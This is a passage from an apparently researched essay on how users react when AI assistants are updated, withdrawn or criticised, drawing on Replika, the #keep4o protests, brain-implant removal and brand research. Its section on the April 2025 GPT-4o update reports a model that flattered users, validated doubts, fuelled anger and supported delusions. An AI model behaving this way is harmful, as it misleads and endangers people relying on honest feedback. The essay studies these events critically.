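De Freitas and colleagues conclude that updates cause mourning because people feel they have lost the original companion. Judging by their own results, this seems to be only part of the explanation. When the companion gained better language skills, people found it considerably different but hardly mourned it. When it had 600 other lovers, they found it only slightly more changed, but mourning nearly doubled. Users appear to mind a change mostly when it damages the relationship, which would upset even someone who was sure the companion was still the same. The researchers also asked about identity and mourning on the same page, so the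 answers can't establish which feeling came first. Imagined grief may also differ from real grief. However, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises a survey of actual Replika users after the February update, in which those who perceived more change in their companion's identity mourned more and reported worse well-being.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of why some changes matter more than others. It concerns robots that people live with for years, but it could apply to software. Ru proposes that a user gradually comes to identify her companion by certain features, such as a shared joke or the way it responds when she is upset. An update that alters one of these features should do more harm than a larger update that leaves them unchanged. Nobody has yet tested the full theory, but it is consistent with users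 minding more when a companion becomes cold than when its grammar improves.

We also don't know how often updates upset people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases since 2023 in which a company altered or ended an AI companion, and analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased immediately afterwards. But 11 of the 30 cases were withdrawals, and only four were changes to the underlying model. If users kept any access, the study included the case only if a negative reaction was documented, so it left out updates that nobody minded.

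### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything users told it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had meant to make the model's personality feel "more intuitive and effective". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which made the update a safety problem as well as an irritation.

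Users noticed the change quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Many people considered the model unusable because of its excessive flattery, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, three days after the release.

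Users' complaints about GPT-4o exposed a real fault. That is a little surprising, because Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users rated conversations that could distort their judgement more favourably than average. GPT-4o's users may have noticed the flattery because it was crude and they could compare the model with the version they had used the week before. If the model had always flattered them, a little less obviously, they would have had no less flattering version to compare it with. OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

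The episode also shows that users can learn little about a model from its name. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted at the time that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already had five major updates under the same name. Someone who said she was attached to GPT-4o, or had mastered it, was talking about several systems in succession.

We don't know how the people who complained regarded ChatGPT. Someone who treats it as a tool would object to useless praise, and someone who treats it as a friend might find it suddenly insincere. Someone who counts it as part of how she thinks might have been alarmed that ChatGPT, which she relied on for a second opinion, had stopped disagreeing with her, or she might have enjoyed the agreement and said nothing.

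### Which reactions need self-extension to explain them?

Having to relearn how to use the model is enough to explain complaints about worse output and wasted habits. These complaints should fade as users discover what the new model is good at, and a user should have few of them if the update introduces no new errors. When users grieve, reassure their companion or complain that it has become cold, this suggests they see the model as a person who has changed.

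If a user treats an assistant as part of herself, she should feel that the company has interfered with her own thinking when it updates the model, even if her results improve. None of the reactions described so far clearly fits that prediction. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users chose more overlap on the circles scale with their Replika than with a close friend, but less than with a close family member. One would expect a partner to rank in the same place, so the result does little to show whether Replika had become part of them.

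OpenAI began switching some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, especially those involving emotional distress, to different models. Do and colleagues report that some users complained of interrupted conversations and of losing the models they preferred for emotional subjects. These users might have felt that their own train of thought had been interrupted, or that they had been transferred to a stranger.

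Even an explicit complaint of interference wouldn't establish that a user sees the assistant as part of themselves, because people also resent losing a choice. Psychologists call the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom "reactance", and Lai cites research showing that forced changes to ordinary websites can provoke it. People can be furious about a redesigned timeline without thinking it is part of their mind.

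A fair test would have to rule out relearning, attachment and reactance as explanations. Researchers could give regular users an update that improves their results and keeps the assistant's manner the same, let half of them choose when to install it, and wait a few weeks for everyone to relearn. If some of the users who chose when to install the update still felt that it had altered their own thinking, all three would explain that feeling poorly.

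### Notice, gradual change and fixed versions

The three kinds of reaction call for different remedies. Notice of an update helps with relearning only if it includes the right information. In the invented example, a true announcement that the new model is more accurate would do harm if it persuaded the user to accept everything. She needs to know which A cases the model now fails on. Developers may not know this themselves, particularly for a chat assistant, which people use for widely varied tasks.

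Warning people about an update may reduce the distress of those who are attached to a companion. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among the more attached. But that experiment tested an ending, and after an update users still have a companion, which may keep disappointing them. In Do and colleagues' own analysis, users reacted worse when a change interrupted the relationship and when the company gave them little help with the transition. The analysis also included poor communication as a risk factor, but it does not stand out in the main results.

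Developers can also try to avoid new errors in the first place. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty during training for each case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much compatibility matters compared with accuracy. In tests, a moderate penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but the last improvements in compatibility required a large loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to individual users, since a new error does no harm to someone who never relied on the model there. The gains varied greatly, from about 4 per cent for some users to about 60 per cent for one. Both methods need a list of right answers, which is available for hospital readmissions but not for the opening paragraph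 of a grant application.

Gradual change seems kinder than a sudden switch and would let users relearn the assistant a little at a time. Ru warns that small changes might still add up until a companion no longer seems the same, although this too is untested. More seriously, gradual change makes faults harder to see. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because the model was so unlike the previous version. If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery over six months, far fewer people might have noticed.

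A fixed version, which stays the same until the user decides to switch, deals with most of these problems. The user in the example keeps her score of 98 and can try the new model on cases where a mistake would do little harm. Choosing when to switch should also reduce reactance, and Lai cites evidence that people adapt better to changes they have chosen. A fixed version only partly helps attached users. In the experiment with the cold companion, being able to go back to the old version reduced mourning, but it was still more than twice as high as when nothing had changed.

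Some users already try to keep their assistant the same when the model is updated. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people steer the model to recover a familiar companion after the platform changes. This costs the developer nothing, but a user who can restore the old personality may also bring back the behavior the update was meant to correct.

Developers have the same problem with any version they promise to leave alone, because its faults stay too. A reasonable compromise is to let users postpone changes in style and ability, but to apply corrections of dangerous behaviour to everyone at once, with an explanation. Even then, the two kinds of change can be hard to separate. Some people presumably liked the version of GPT-4o that agreed with everything they said. If they had been able to keep it, OpenAI's rollback would not have reached the users most at risk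 from that version.

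## How do users react when the model is withdrawn?

When a model is withdrawn, its user has to replace it or do without it, whereas she can relearn an assistant that has only been updated. The closest precedent for withdrawal is still the removal of a brain implant.

### An implant that predicted seizures

In an Australian trial, surgeons gave 15 people with severe epilepsy an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, and software that had learned each person's patterns sent a forecast to a handheld device. The person could take medicine or find somewhere safe. Like an AI assistant, the implant gave advice and left the user to act on it.

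Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the recipients. Four said the implant had given them more confidence or control, although one of them didn't think it had changed him as a person. A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth had never thought of herself as epileptic. The constant beeping made her feel ill all the time, and she felt she had no control and became depressed.

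Only one of the six described the implant as part of herself. She was among the four with more confidence. She said it had felt "like an alien at first", but later "it was me, it became me". She could bake and take a bath safely, she slept better, and she trusted her own decisions.

NeuroVista, the company behind the implant, ran out of money in 2013. The implant had to come out because nobody would be left to deal with a flat battery or a broken lead. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) follows one participant, apparently the same woman, over six years. After the removal she reported lasting trauma and felt she had lost the ability to act that the implant had given her. News reports name her as Rita Leggett. She couldn't go to the supermarket by herself before the trial, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*.

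Her case is the clearest example of someone feeling she had lost part of herself with a device, but it is not a pure one. The removal also left her with seizures she couldn't predict, which would have harmed even someone who regarded the implant as mere equipment. She also sometimes spoke of the implant as a companion. She said "We became one" and compared it to a teddy bear, and *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* notes that she talked about it like a partner.

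Hannah Galvin had the same kind of implant and wanted to rip it out. She told AFP, in Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*, that it went off so often she thought it was faulty, but she was having more than 100 seizures a day. She came to feel that "there's somebody in my head and it's not me", and she was relieved when it was removed. Another woman had come to see the same technology as part of herself, so we can't tell from a product's design alone how its users will regard it.

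The same article describes Ian Burkhart, whose implant let him move his paralysed hand. He lost the implant after seven and a half years, when the funding ran out. He called it "a sad time", but he had only used the implant in a laboratory a couple of times a week, which made the loss easier. His scalp had also become infected, which gave him a reason to be glad the implant was gone.

It is hard to say how common Leggett's reaction is. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on the removal of brain and spinal cord implants. Eighty-three reported removals because of medical complications, most often infection. Only seven discussed identity, and very few recorded what patients thought. This may be because patients seldom feel that they have lost part of themselves, or because researchers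 seldom asked.

### Can someone agree in advance to lose part of herself?

Zhao and Lin think a trial participant can understand and freely sign an advance agreement to have her implant removed, and that the agreement may still not justify removing the implant years later, once it feels like part of her.

Zhao and Lin argue that when the participant signs, she can't know what living with the implant will be like. That alone proves little, since serious illness and childbirth also change people in ways they couldn't foresee. Zhao and Lin therefore add that she agreed to give up a medical device, but would now be giving up something through which she acts.

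One objection is that people can bind their future selves, as when a patient writes instructions for her medical care. Zhao and Lin reply that such instructions don't generally override a patient who is still competent and has changed her mind. They would ask participants for consent again at set points, such as after participants have learned to control the implant and when the trial is about to end. If the implant has become part of someone, she should normally be able to keep it, provided this is safe and somebody can maintain it. Maintenance would have been difficult in Leggett's case because the company had closed.

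Zhao and Lin would judge whether an implant has become part of someone by signs such as distress at the idea of losing it, though dependence alone can cause such distress. A stronger sign on their list is that people blame themselves for the device's errors. In an interview study they describe, one user of a brain-controlled device "got cross" with themselves after a wrong command and attributed the error to poor concentration.

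Some objections to forced removal don't rely on the idea that the implant is part of the mind. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) analyses Leggett's case using both theories that let the mind extend into a device and theories that confine it to the brain. Existing rights to privacy and bodily integrity may also cover much of the harm, as a critic whom Zhao and Lin discuss has argued.

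Only part of the consent argument applies to AI assistants. The grant writer accepted Anthropic's terms before she knew how much she would rely on Claude, so her agreement is poor evidence of what she would lose if a model disappeared. But losing a model involves no surgery, and a developer runs each model for many people at once, so giving one user a right to keep it would oblige the company to keep running it. The argument is therefore stronger support for warning her and helping her prepare than for giving her a right to keep the model.

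### The replacement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5. While presenting the new model, it had GPT-4o compose a eulogy for itself. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. Once an ordinary account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5.

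Users protested within hours of GPT-4o's withdrawal, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English. A Japanese commenter who had cried all morning called the old model "a friend of my heart" and asked OpenAI to let people choose it again. An English-speaking commenter complained that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

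Some of the early complaints about quality had a technical cause. GPT-5 was meant to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons for longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 8 August that this switch had broken for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). People who compared GPT-5 with the withdrawn model during that time were therefore not seeing GPT-5 work as OpenAI had intended.

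In the same post, Altman said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) reported that free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that he also admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows".

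On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It had since tried to build these qualities into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

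Even 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. OpenAI didn't say whether "users" included people on free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If it did and, say, one user in 20 paid, then 2 per cent of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so. Either way, nearly everyone was using other models, although some may just have kept the default.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Anyone who had found GPT-5.1 warm enough to replace GPT-4o then had to find another replacement.

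### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and marked those that mentioned dependence on GPT-4o for work or an emotional attachment to it. About 13 per cent mentioned dependence for work and 27 per cent mentioned attachment. Almost half of the posts that mentioned dependence for work also mentioned attachment, so only about 7 per cent of all the posts mentioned dependence for work alone.

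The posts about attachment mostly describe the model as a separate person. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye to Hugh, whom they called their best AI friend. A third asked people not to hate GPT-5, because OpenAI's greed was not its fault. Even a user who lost GPT-4o as a "partner in my creative business" credited the model, writing that "their creativity has helped me many times". A user who counted GPT-4o as part of how she thinks would be more likely to say that her own creativity had suffered.

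Many protesters also objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai searched the posts for words about losing a choice and, separately, for words about rights, such as consent and having a say. Of the posts that mentioned a lost choice, 27.7 per cent also used words about rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the other posts. Posts that mentioned a lost choice were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal.

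Lai also graded the posts by how coercive their wording was. Among the 41 posts that said plainly that OpenAI had removed a choice, 14.6 per cent used the language of rights, no more than among posts with milder wording or none. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 did (51.6 per cent). The average account in the collection posted about four times, so a few people could have written most of those 16 posts. People who write in a political style may also use both coercive wording and the language of rights whatever has upset them.

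### Reactance

Lai attributes the pattern to reactance, the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in a 1966 book. People may resist openly, look for a way around the restriction or recruit others to help. Open coercion tends to provoke them more than a limit that happens to exist. For example, a diner who wouldn't notice that a dish was missing from the menu may be furious if the waiter takes it off her plate.

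Reactance theory fits the August protest well in some respects. Without warning, OpenAI had removed an option people were paying for, and at first it gave them no way to keep it. The theory also helps explain how people could campaign for a model that few used once they had it back, since a choice can matter to people who don't use it. But reactance doesn't explain why people named their companions or said goodbye to them.

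These percentages don't measure how common the reactions are among all users. Anyone who writes #keep4o already wants to keep GPT-4o, and people who didn't notice the change, or preferred GPT-5, had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai could have found the same 27 per cent whether one user in ten was attached to GPT-4o or one in 100,000. The posts are also public, and protesters who want a company to reverse a decision have a reason to sound as hurt as they can.

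### Six thousand accounts over eight months

A larger collection has the same limit but also covers the final withdrawal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, so GPT-4o's most committed users did not take the second withdrawal more calmly than the first, even with two weeks' notice and a choice of newer models.

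A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts by the reasons they gave. About 40 per cent of the usable posts gave at least one:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No replacement was as good | 28.2% |
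| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

A post could give two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. They are also approximate, because Wu has so far checked the sorting on only 200 posts, and one human reader agreed moderately with a panel of language models on several of the categories.

The smallest category in the table is the closest to self-extension. It covers ways of working that a user and GPT-4o had developed together for writing, study or decision-making. But 63 per cent of these posts also mentioned trust or a relationship, and no category was designed for people who felt they had lost part of their own mind. Some posts that described this feeling may have been counted in other categories.

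Wu's count of demands supports the view that choice and fair treatment mattered a great deal. Users called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46 per cent of the posts with a specific demand, and asked for access to GPT-4o in 42 per cent. They asked for more control over which model they used in about 20 per cent, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1 per cent.

The protesters' most common complaint about GPT-4o's successors, that they were cold and robotic, may have been wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that the newer models were just as empathetic by a clinician's standards. People who still miss GPT-4o may be missing its manner, or the history they had with it.

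### The shutdown of Soulmate

ChatGPT continued after GPT-4o was withdrawn, but users of Soulmate, an AI companion app, lost the whole service. Jaime Banks studied their reactions in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). According to Lai's summary, how people coped depended on what they took the companion to be. Those who saw it as something that could move, such as a personality or a set of data, tried to "reincarnate" it on another app. Those who thought it existed only within Soulmate grieved as if it had died. Others saw it as a mere function.

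Lai found few such attempts to move among the #keep4o posts, and suggests that people thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. Similarly, only about 2 per cent of the usable posts in Wu's data were mainly about alternatives. However, people who had already settled in elsewhere were unlikely to post under a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o. The August protesters could also hope that OpenAI would reverse its decision, which it did. Soulmate's users had no reason to campaign if the service was closing for good.

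### Two weeks without any AI assistant

To learn about ordinary users, researchers need people who didn't choose to join a protest. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so they resembled the grant writer more than Replika's users.

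The people who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people face to face. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The two-week group's emotional state and working time did not reliably differ from the one-day group's.

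This doesn't look like mourning, but Zhao and colleagues report no measure of craving, grief or a sense of loss. The nearest evidence is indirect. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 19 per cent used an assistant at least once when they shouldn't have, compared with 8 per cent in the one-day group. They may have craved it, had a deadline or forgotten. The rates are hard to compare because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6.

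Feelings of competence bear more directly on self-extension, because people who feel that an assistant is one of their own abilities should feel less capable without it. Zhao and colleagues asked participants how competent they felt, and found no significant difference between the groups at the end of the two weeks. Two weeks later, with access restored, those who had gone without the assistant for longer felt more competent, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and more in control of their lives. Perhaps they had discovered that they could manage without it. These results are averages, so a few people may still have felt much worse.

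In the follow-up survey, the two-week group also reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two-week group had cut its use by an average of 68 minutes over two weeks, but this change did not differ reliably from the other group's. The break may have changed what people thought about their AI use more than how much they used it.

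The experiment is better evidence about a pause than about a withdrawal. Participants knew they would get ChatGPT back with their old conversations, whereas someone who had named her companion Rui believed he was gone. Participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. A person who felt ChatGPT was part of her mind, or who loved it, would probably have refused, so the study may have excluded the people a withdrawal would hurt most. And because participants gave up every assistant at once, the results can't show whether anyone would have missed a particular model.

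### A lost self, a lost companion or a lost choice?

The loss of a companion best explains how the protesters reacted. They gave the model names, worried about its death and wanted to say goodbye, as one would expect if they saw it as another person. The loss of choice is the second-best explanation, and it probably did much to turn private disappointment into a campaign. Many people felt both losses, like the Japanese commenter who grieved for a friend and asked for the model menu back.

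Leggett came close to saying that she had lost an ability of her own, as self-extension predicts. The posts that Lai and Wu describe contain nothing as clear. This is only weak evidence against self-extension, because people who feel a little less sharp at work have less reason to post about it than people who have lost a friend. They also may not have lost much. The grant writer might regard "Claude" as part of how she thinks and hardly notice which model she is using, so withdrawing one model would not take that part away.

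Researchers could interview people some months after a model is withdrawn, once they have a replacement that does their work equally well. If some people say they have lost an ability of their own, even though their results are as good as before, they would be the first clear cases of users treating a model as part of themselves.

### Notice, legacy access, export and farewells

Disrupted work habits are the easiest loss to remedy, because people mainly need time to adapt. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. Its *Model release notes* show that in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, compared with none for GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI also offers legacy access, which keeps an old model available after a new one has taken over. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes this as a limited period in which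 organisations can finish projects and adapt.

Legacy access, like a fixed version, should reduce reactance, but it only postpones the loss for users attached to a model. OpenAI said in August that it would monitor how many people used GPT-4o, so users who loved it spent the next six months knowing they might lose it. Users would have found an end date less pleasant to hear at the start, but they could have prepared for it more easily.

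A narrower option is to keep the model available to software developers. After February 2026, they could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, as could anyone else willing to set it up. But Wu points out that this version dated from November 2024. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the later version, which matched what people had been using in ChatGPT. A user who brought Rui back this way might have found an earlier Rui, without whatever the later updates had added.

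Export lets a user take her conversations, instructions and stored memories to another service. For the grant writer, this could be the most valuable remedy, since her notes on funders and her preferred style would survive any change of model. If she relies on an assistant as Otto relies on his notebook, export lets her keep the information she relies on. It can also help people who think of a companion as a personality that can move, as some of Soulmate's users did. It offers little to the user who believed that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Lai recommends archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model, but the #keep4o studies didn't test whether these reduce distress.

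A farewell period would at least have met the wish to say goodbye to Hugh, and Kim and colleagues' experiment with advance warnings gives some reason to think it would help. But a model that begs to stay would make the parting worse, and a eulogy in a product launch may strike a grieving user as mockery. A plain announcement with a date, and a few weeks to finish and save conversations, would probably do more good.

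*Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* recommends planning before a trial for what each participant will need afterwards, which can include continued access to the device and psychological support. However, *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* found that Dutch ethics committees don't often discuss removal when they review a study. AI developers could plan ahead more cheaply by stating a minimum lifetime for each model when they release it, so that people know how long they can count on it before they build a business or a friendship around it.

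## How do users react when the model is criticised?

Users lose nothing when a model is criticised. If a journalist reports that Claude invents sources, the grant writer still has the same assistant, and her habits still work. So if the report upsets her, she can't be reacting to wasted habits or a lost choice, which explain much of the anger about updates and withdrawals.

If a user counts Claude as part of how she thinks, she will probably take a report of a fault in Claude as a comment on her own competence and feel worse about herself. She will probably also keep rating Claude as highly as before, because admitting the fault would mean thinking less of herself. If something unrelated restores her confidence, she should find the fault easier to admit. Consumer researchers have tested these predictions with brands.

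### Bad news about a favourite brand

Shirley Cheng, Tiffany Barnett White and Lan Nguyen Chaplin published the best-known experiments in 2012, studying "self-brand connection", the extent to which a brand is part of a person's self-image. The Daily Illini's *University researcher explores how connection to brand affects self esteem* (2011) describes the procedure. Participants completed a self-esteem questionnaire before and after reading bad news about their favourite brand. Someone devoted to Adidas, for example, might read that the company's Olympic sponsorship had been a marketing flop.

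People with a strong connection to the brand reported lower self-esteem after the bad news. They were more likely to agree with statements such as "I'm not the person I want to be", although nobody had criticised them and they had lost nothing from the flop. White said that liking a brand or using it often was not enough to produce this reaction. If the same is true of AI assistants, using Claude daily for a year doesn't by itself make someone take criticism of it personally.

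Strongly connected people also kept their high opinion of the brand, while people with a weak connection lowered theirs. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues used self-affirmation, in which people think or write about something they value, such as their religion or friendships, and so feel more secure about themselves. After an unrelated self-affirmation task, strongly connected people lowered their ratings as much as everyone else, according to the paper's summary, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia.

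This result is the most informative of the three because it helps distinguish self-protection from well-founded doubt about the bad news. Someone learns nothing about Adidas by writing about her friendships, so if doing so changes her rating of the brand, she was probably protecting herself. White drew that conclusion in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brand-conscious consumers take bad news to heart*, saying that the defence is "really more about the self than the brand".

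Monika Lisjak, Angela Lee and Wendi Gardner reached a similar conclusion from four studies in *When a threat to the brand is a threat* (2012), but found the defence only in people who identified with the brand, had low implicit self-esteem and had been led to think about themselves. Implicit self-esteem is a person's automatic feeling about herself, which psychologists measure indirectly instead of asking her. People with high implicit self-esteem did not react this way, even if they identified with the brand.

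In an experiment Van Camp describes in *Love Thyself, Love Thy Brand*, participants read an editorial criticising Starbucks. Self-conscious people with low self-esteem who already liked the company rated it more favourably afterwards. In another experiment, students at Northwestern University first rated the intelligence and prospects of people at their own university and another. Those with low self-esteem favoured their own university, and then no longer defended Starbucks.

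When something people identify with is criticised, they can also turn to other things they identify with. In research described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013), some people who read negative information about their own university came to prefer things linked to it, such as its bookstore, and also products linked to their gender. Similarly, a user who reads that Claude is unreliable might take more pride in her profession and never mention Claude, so a study that counted only users who defended Claude would miss her reaction.

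### Other reasons to resist bad news

Researchers were familiar with customers resisting criticism of brands before anyone linked this to self-esteem. Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava reported in 2000 that customers committed to a brand argue against negative publicity about it. *Immunizing customers against negative brand related information* (2023) describes strengthening the relationship with customers as the traditional way to make them resist negative information.

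Some of this resistance is reasonable. Suppose the grant writer has checked 500 facts that Claude gave her and found 480 of them correct, or 96 per cent. If she then reads about one invented source and adds it to her tally, the figure falls to 95.8 per cent. She is right to keep her opinion of Claude, provided her checks would have caught the same kind of error. A report that Claude invents a tenth of its sources on a subject she has never checked should change her opinion much more.

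The self-affirmation result also needs more support. Jhih-Syuan Lin (2012), in *The Nature and Effects of Consumer Identity Fusion in Consumer-Brand Relationships*, reports a similar experiment with 191 American car owners. The owners first rated how far they felt at one with their car's brand, which Lin calls fusion. They then read an invented consumer report saying either that their car might have faulty heating and air conditioning or that the manufacturer's factories were unsafe. Afterwards, about half wrote about a value that mattered to them, and the rest described their previous 48 hours.

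Fusion had almost no relation to the change in owners' ratings (a coefficient of −0.01), and affirming a value did not reliably alter the ratings, whether owners were highly fused or not. These results don't fit the idea that people defend a brand to protect themselves, which predicts that more fused owners would keep their ratings up unless they had affirmed a value. More fused owners seem to have accepted the bad news about as readily as other people, but they were still more willing to stay with the brand and buy from it again.

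This is a partial but not decisive failure to replicate. Fusion may differ from the connection that Cheng and colleagues measured, and participants' average fusion was only 3.26 out of 7. Each combination of report and writing task had between 40 and 59 people, a small number for detecting an effect confined to the most fused. Participants also wrote about their values after reading the report, when they may already have made up their minds about it.

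A strong connection can also make people harsher. White suggested that an Apple enthusiast who learned about working conditions in iPhone factories might decide that this was "not something I want to be a part of". By the same logic, a user who regards an assistant as part of herself would excuse an ordinary mistake but might drop the assistant if she learned of a fault that offends her values.

### Tests with AI assistants

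No published experiment appears to have shown users criticism of their own assistant and measured the effect on their self-esteem. No research on how users react to such criticism measures self-extension either, so for now the prediction rests on studies of sports shoes, coffee and cars.

Brands may be a poor guide in one respect. The failure of an Adidas sponsorship has no practical consequences for someone wearing the shoes, but a fault in Claude may mean the grant writer has already sent an application with mistakes in it. That gives her a good reason to doubt her own work, so her self-esteem might fall even if she regards Claude as only a tool.

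*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users who realised their confidence was built on its flattery became demotivated and questioned whether their work was any good. Their doubt would be reasonable even without self-extension, because anyone who learns that their only reviewer praises everything should reconsider the work that reviewer praised. The finding is consistent with users feeling a fault in the model as a fault in themselves, but it doesn't establish that they do.

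Many users in the study criticised ChatGPT themselves. They complained that it failed to push back when people behaved badly, and that constant validation could encourage someone to cut off friends and relatives. Others defended the validation, with some comparing it to established principles of psychotherapy and some saying it had improved their mental health. Neither group was asked whether they saw ChatGPT as part of themselves.

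### How GPT-4o's defenders answered its critics

The most serious accusation that members of the campaign to keep GPT-4o had to answer was that the model harmed people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* linked the model's flattery to delusions, and noted that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits over conversations people had with ChatGPT before killing themselves. According to Wu, OpenAI itself listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

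Critics often accused the users as well as the model. Xiangyi Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a short study of online discussions in English and Chinese, recounts that Altman described the people who resisted GPT-5 as wanting a "yes man", and spoke of delusion. Some Reddit users who preferred GPT-5 called GPT-4o's defenders lonely and unloved, or said the defenders used ChatGPT only for conversation, not for real work. The Gizmodo article began by calling the defenders "the saddest people you know". In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and added "I hope it dies soon".

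Some defenders replied with screenshots of GPT-4o and GPT-5 answering the same request, to show that GPT-4o did better. The screenshots are evidence against the claim that these users were merely sentimental, but not against the claim that GPT-4o was dangerous, since a model can write well and still encourage a delusion. Others defended the relationship itself. In one post quoted by Lai, a user denied that the connection between people and AI was a flaw and called it "a bond that matters".

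A third group disputed the critics' right to judge them. Another user in Lai's collection compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" while insisting that it knew what the child wanted. Xiangyi Lin agrees, arguing that Altman treated real emotions as symptoms and that users heard the same condescension in GPT-5.

The campaign's fullest reply is a case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI. It draws partly on the posts Wu analysed, and reports that 6 per cent of explicit claims were demands to stop treating users as ill for valuing a relationship with an AI, while 55 per cent were about access and accountability. The 6 per cent does not measure how many people felt insulted, because someone who did could still use her post to ask for the model back.

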